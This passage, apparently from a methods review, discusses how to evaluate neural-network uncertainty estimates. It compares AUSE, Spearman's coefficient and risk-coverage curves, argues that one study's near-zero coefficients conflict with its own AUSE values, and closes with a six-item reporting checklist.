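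For a decision, one point on the curve is often more useful than the area. A clinic that accepts an error rate of at most 5% needs to know how many cases the network can handle at that rate, which is seven out of ten in the example. The clinic must choose the threshold on separate data, so the error rate on new cases may differ from the target. Neither AURC nor a rank coefficient measures this gap. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) reports the average gap between the target and the actual error rate on the test set.

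### The dispute over Spearman's coefficient

Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues advise against using Spearman's coefficient for uncertainty and recommend AUSE instead. In their experiments, the coefficient was unstable on small test sets and went to zero on large ones. Xiang, Barnes and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Modeling Uncertainty Degree for Monocular Depth Estimation*, recommend Spearman's coefficient over AUSE, because a more accurate model can get a lower AUSE without having better uncertainties. Pernot objects to using the coefficient alone to validate or compare methods, because without a target value nobody can tell whether it is high or low.

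#### A coefficient that should not be zero

The evidence for the first position has a serious problem. In one of Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues' artificial datasets, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.4 × |cos(1.5πx)| for x between −1 and 1, so it varies from 0 to 0.4. They evaluated the true noise level as an uncertainty signal on 1,000 test points, so the signal was calibrated by construction. The arctan formula for calibrated normal errors, applied to all pairs of points, implies a Spearman coefficient of about 0.5, with a standard error of about 0.03, but they report 0.028.

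Their own AUSE for the true noise level, 0.23, contradicts this value. On these data, the true noise level should give about 0.21 and a random order about 0.65, so the true noise level ordered the errors about as well as it should have.

The conflict is even clearer in a second dataset, where each point lies near one of two curves, chosen at random. A deep ensemble predicted the average of the two curves, so its error was about half the distance between them, and its variance closely tracked that error. AUSE was 0.007, which indicates an almost perfect ordering and should mean a Spearman coefficient close to 1, but the reported coefficient was −0.042.

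Test points near x = 0 have similar predicted uncertainties but very different errors, and Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues give this as the reason for the low values. This scatter doesn't explain the low values, because the arctan formula already includes it when it gives 0.5 instead of 1 for a calibrated signal. Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues also argue that the scatter weakens the correlation less when the points are sparse. But the probability that two random predictions are in the right order doesn't depend on the size of the test set, so with more data the coefficient should settle near 0.5.

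All twelve coefficients in the artificial tests lie within 0.045 of zero, which is what two unrelated lists of 1,000 values would produce. Coefficients from unrelated lists would also be further from zero in small test sets and closer to it in large ones. The cause is unknown, but it may be a mistake in ranking or pairing the values. The reported 0.008 for constant noise is correct, because there is nothing to rank. Overall, the results are not a reason to abandon the coefficient.

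#### Accuracy and AUSE

Xiang and colleagues have a better case, but it applies mainly to one version of AUSE. They estimated the distance to each point in photographs of indoor and street scenes, and computed Spearman's coefficient within each image. Their AUSE was the area between the curves, without division by the error of the whole set. The table adds that division. "Prototypes" is a rival method that measures distance to learned examples, and "own method" is the version of their method built on the same type of network. Dropout used only three passes.

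| Signal and scenes | Root mean squared error | AUSE, undivided | AUSE, divided | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, indoor | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Dropout, street | 3.38 | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.58 |
| Prototypes, indoor | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Own method, indoor | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Prototypes, street | 3.08 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.67 |
| Own method, street | 2.55 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.68 |

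Every signal scores worse on undivided AUSE for street scenes, where the errors are several times larger, even though Spearman's coefficient is much higher there. After the division, AUSE matches Spearman's coefficient on which scenes are better ranked, and the two methods that tie on Spearman's coefficient nearly tie on AUSE. The formula that Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues give includes the division, so much of the disagreement arises because two different quantities are both called AUSE. *Image Fidelity is Not Field Fidelity* (2026) also uses a normalized version for comparisons, because the raw area depends on both the size of the errors and the quality of the ranking.

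Pernot's objection applies to AUSE as much as to the coefficient. Using the true noise level as the uncertainty estimate still gave an AUSE of 0.23 on one dataset and 0.59 on the one with constant noise, so an AUSE of zero is as unrealistic a target as a coefficient of 1. A reference coefficient or a simulated curve provides a realistic target for either measure.

The better choice also depends on the use. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for protein engineering* describes the rank coefficient as especially relevant for choosing which proteins to measure next, since that requires only a good ranking. It suggests that calibration may matter more where safety is at stake. Reporting both AUSE and Spearman's coefficient takes little extra work, and *Probabilistic Pyramidal Optical Flow via Iterated Extended Kalman Filtering over Image Resolutions* (2026) reports both.

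### A short reporting procedure

For a test of dropout spread, the following items would let a reader judge the result:

1. **The test set.** State where the inputs come from, how many there are, how they are grouped (by patient, image or molecule family), and what share is unusually difficult. For classification, give the error rate.
2. **The passes.** Give their number and the dropout rate in training and at prediction. Two separate batches of passes on the same inputs show how much of the spread is noise.
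3. **The coefficient with a confidence interval.** Resample whole groups if the predictions are not independent. For right-or-wrong answers, add AUROC.
4. **The reference coefficient.** For numerical predictions, compute it after rescaling the spread on separate data, and include the noise from the limited number of passes.
5. **A curve.** Use a sparsification curve with a simulated reference for numerical predictions and a risk-coverage curve for classification. Add the curve of a simple baseline, such as the predicted value or the confidence of a single pass.
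6. **Large errors at low spread.** Count how many of the largest 5% of errors belong to the half of the predictions with the smallest spread, and look at those cases individually.

The last count can be reassuring even when the coefficient is low. Suppose a test set has 1,000 X-rays and calibrated standard deviations distributed evenly between 0.5 and 1.5 months, which gives a coefficient of about 0.31. Of the 50 largest errors, about 4 would fall in the half with the smallest spread, compared with 25 if spread and error were unrelated. If a real network with the same coefficient had 15 in that half, its spread would fail to flag many of the errors that matter most.
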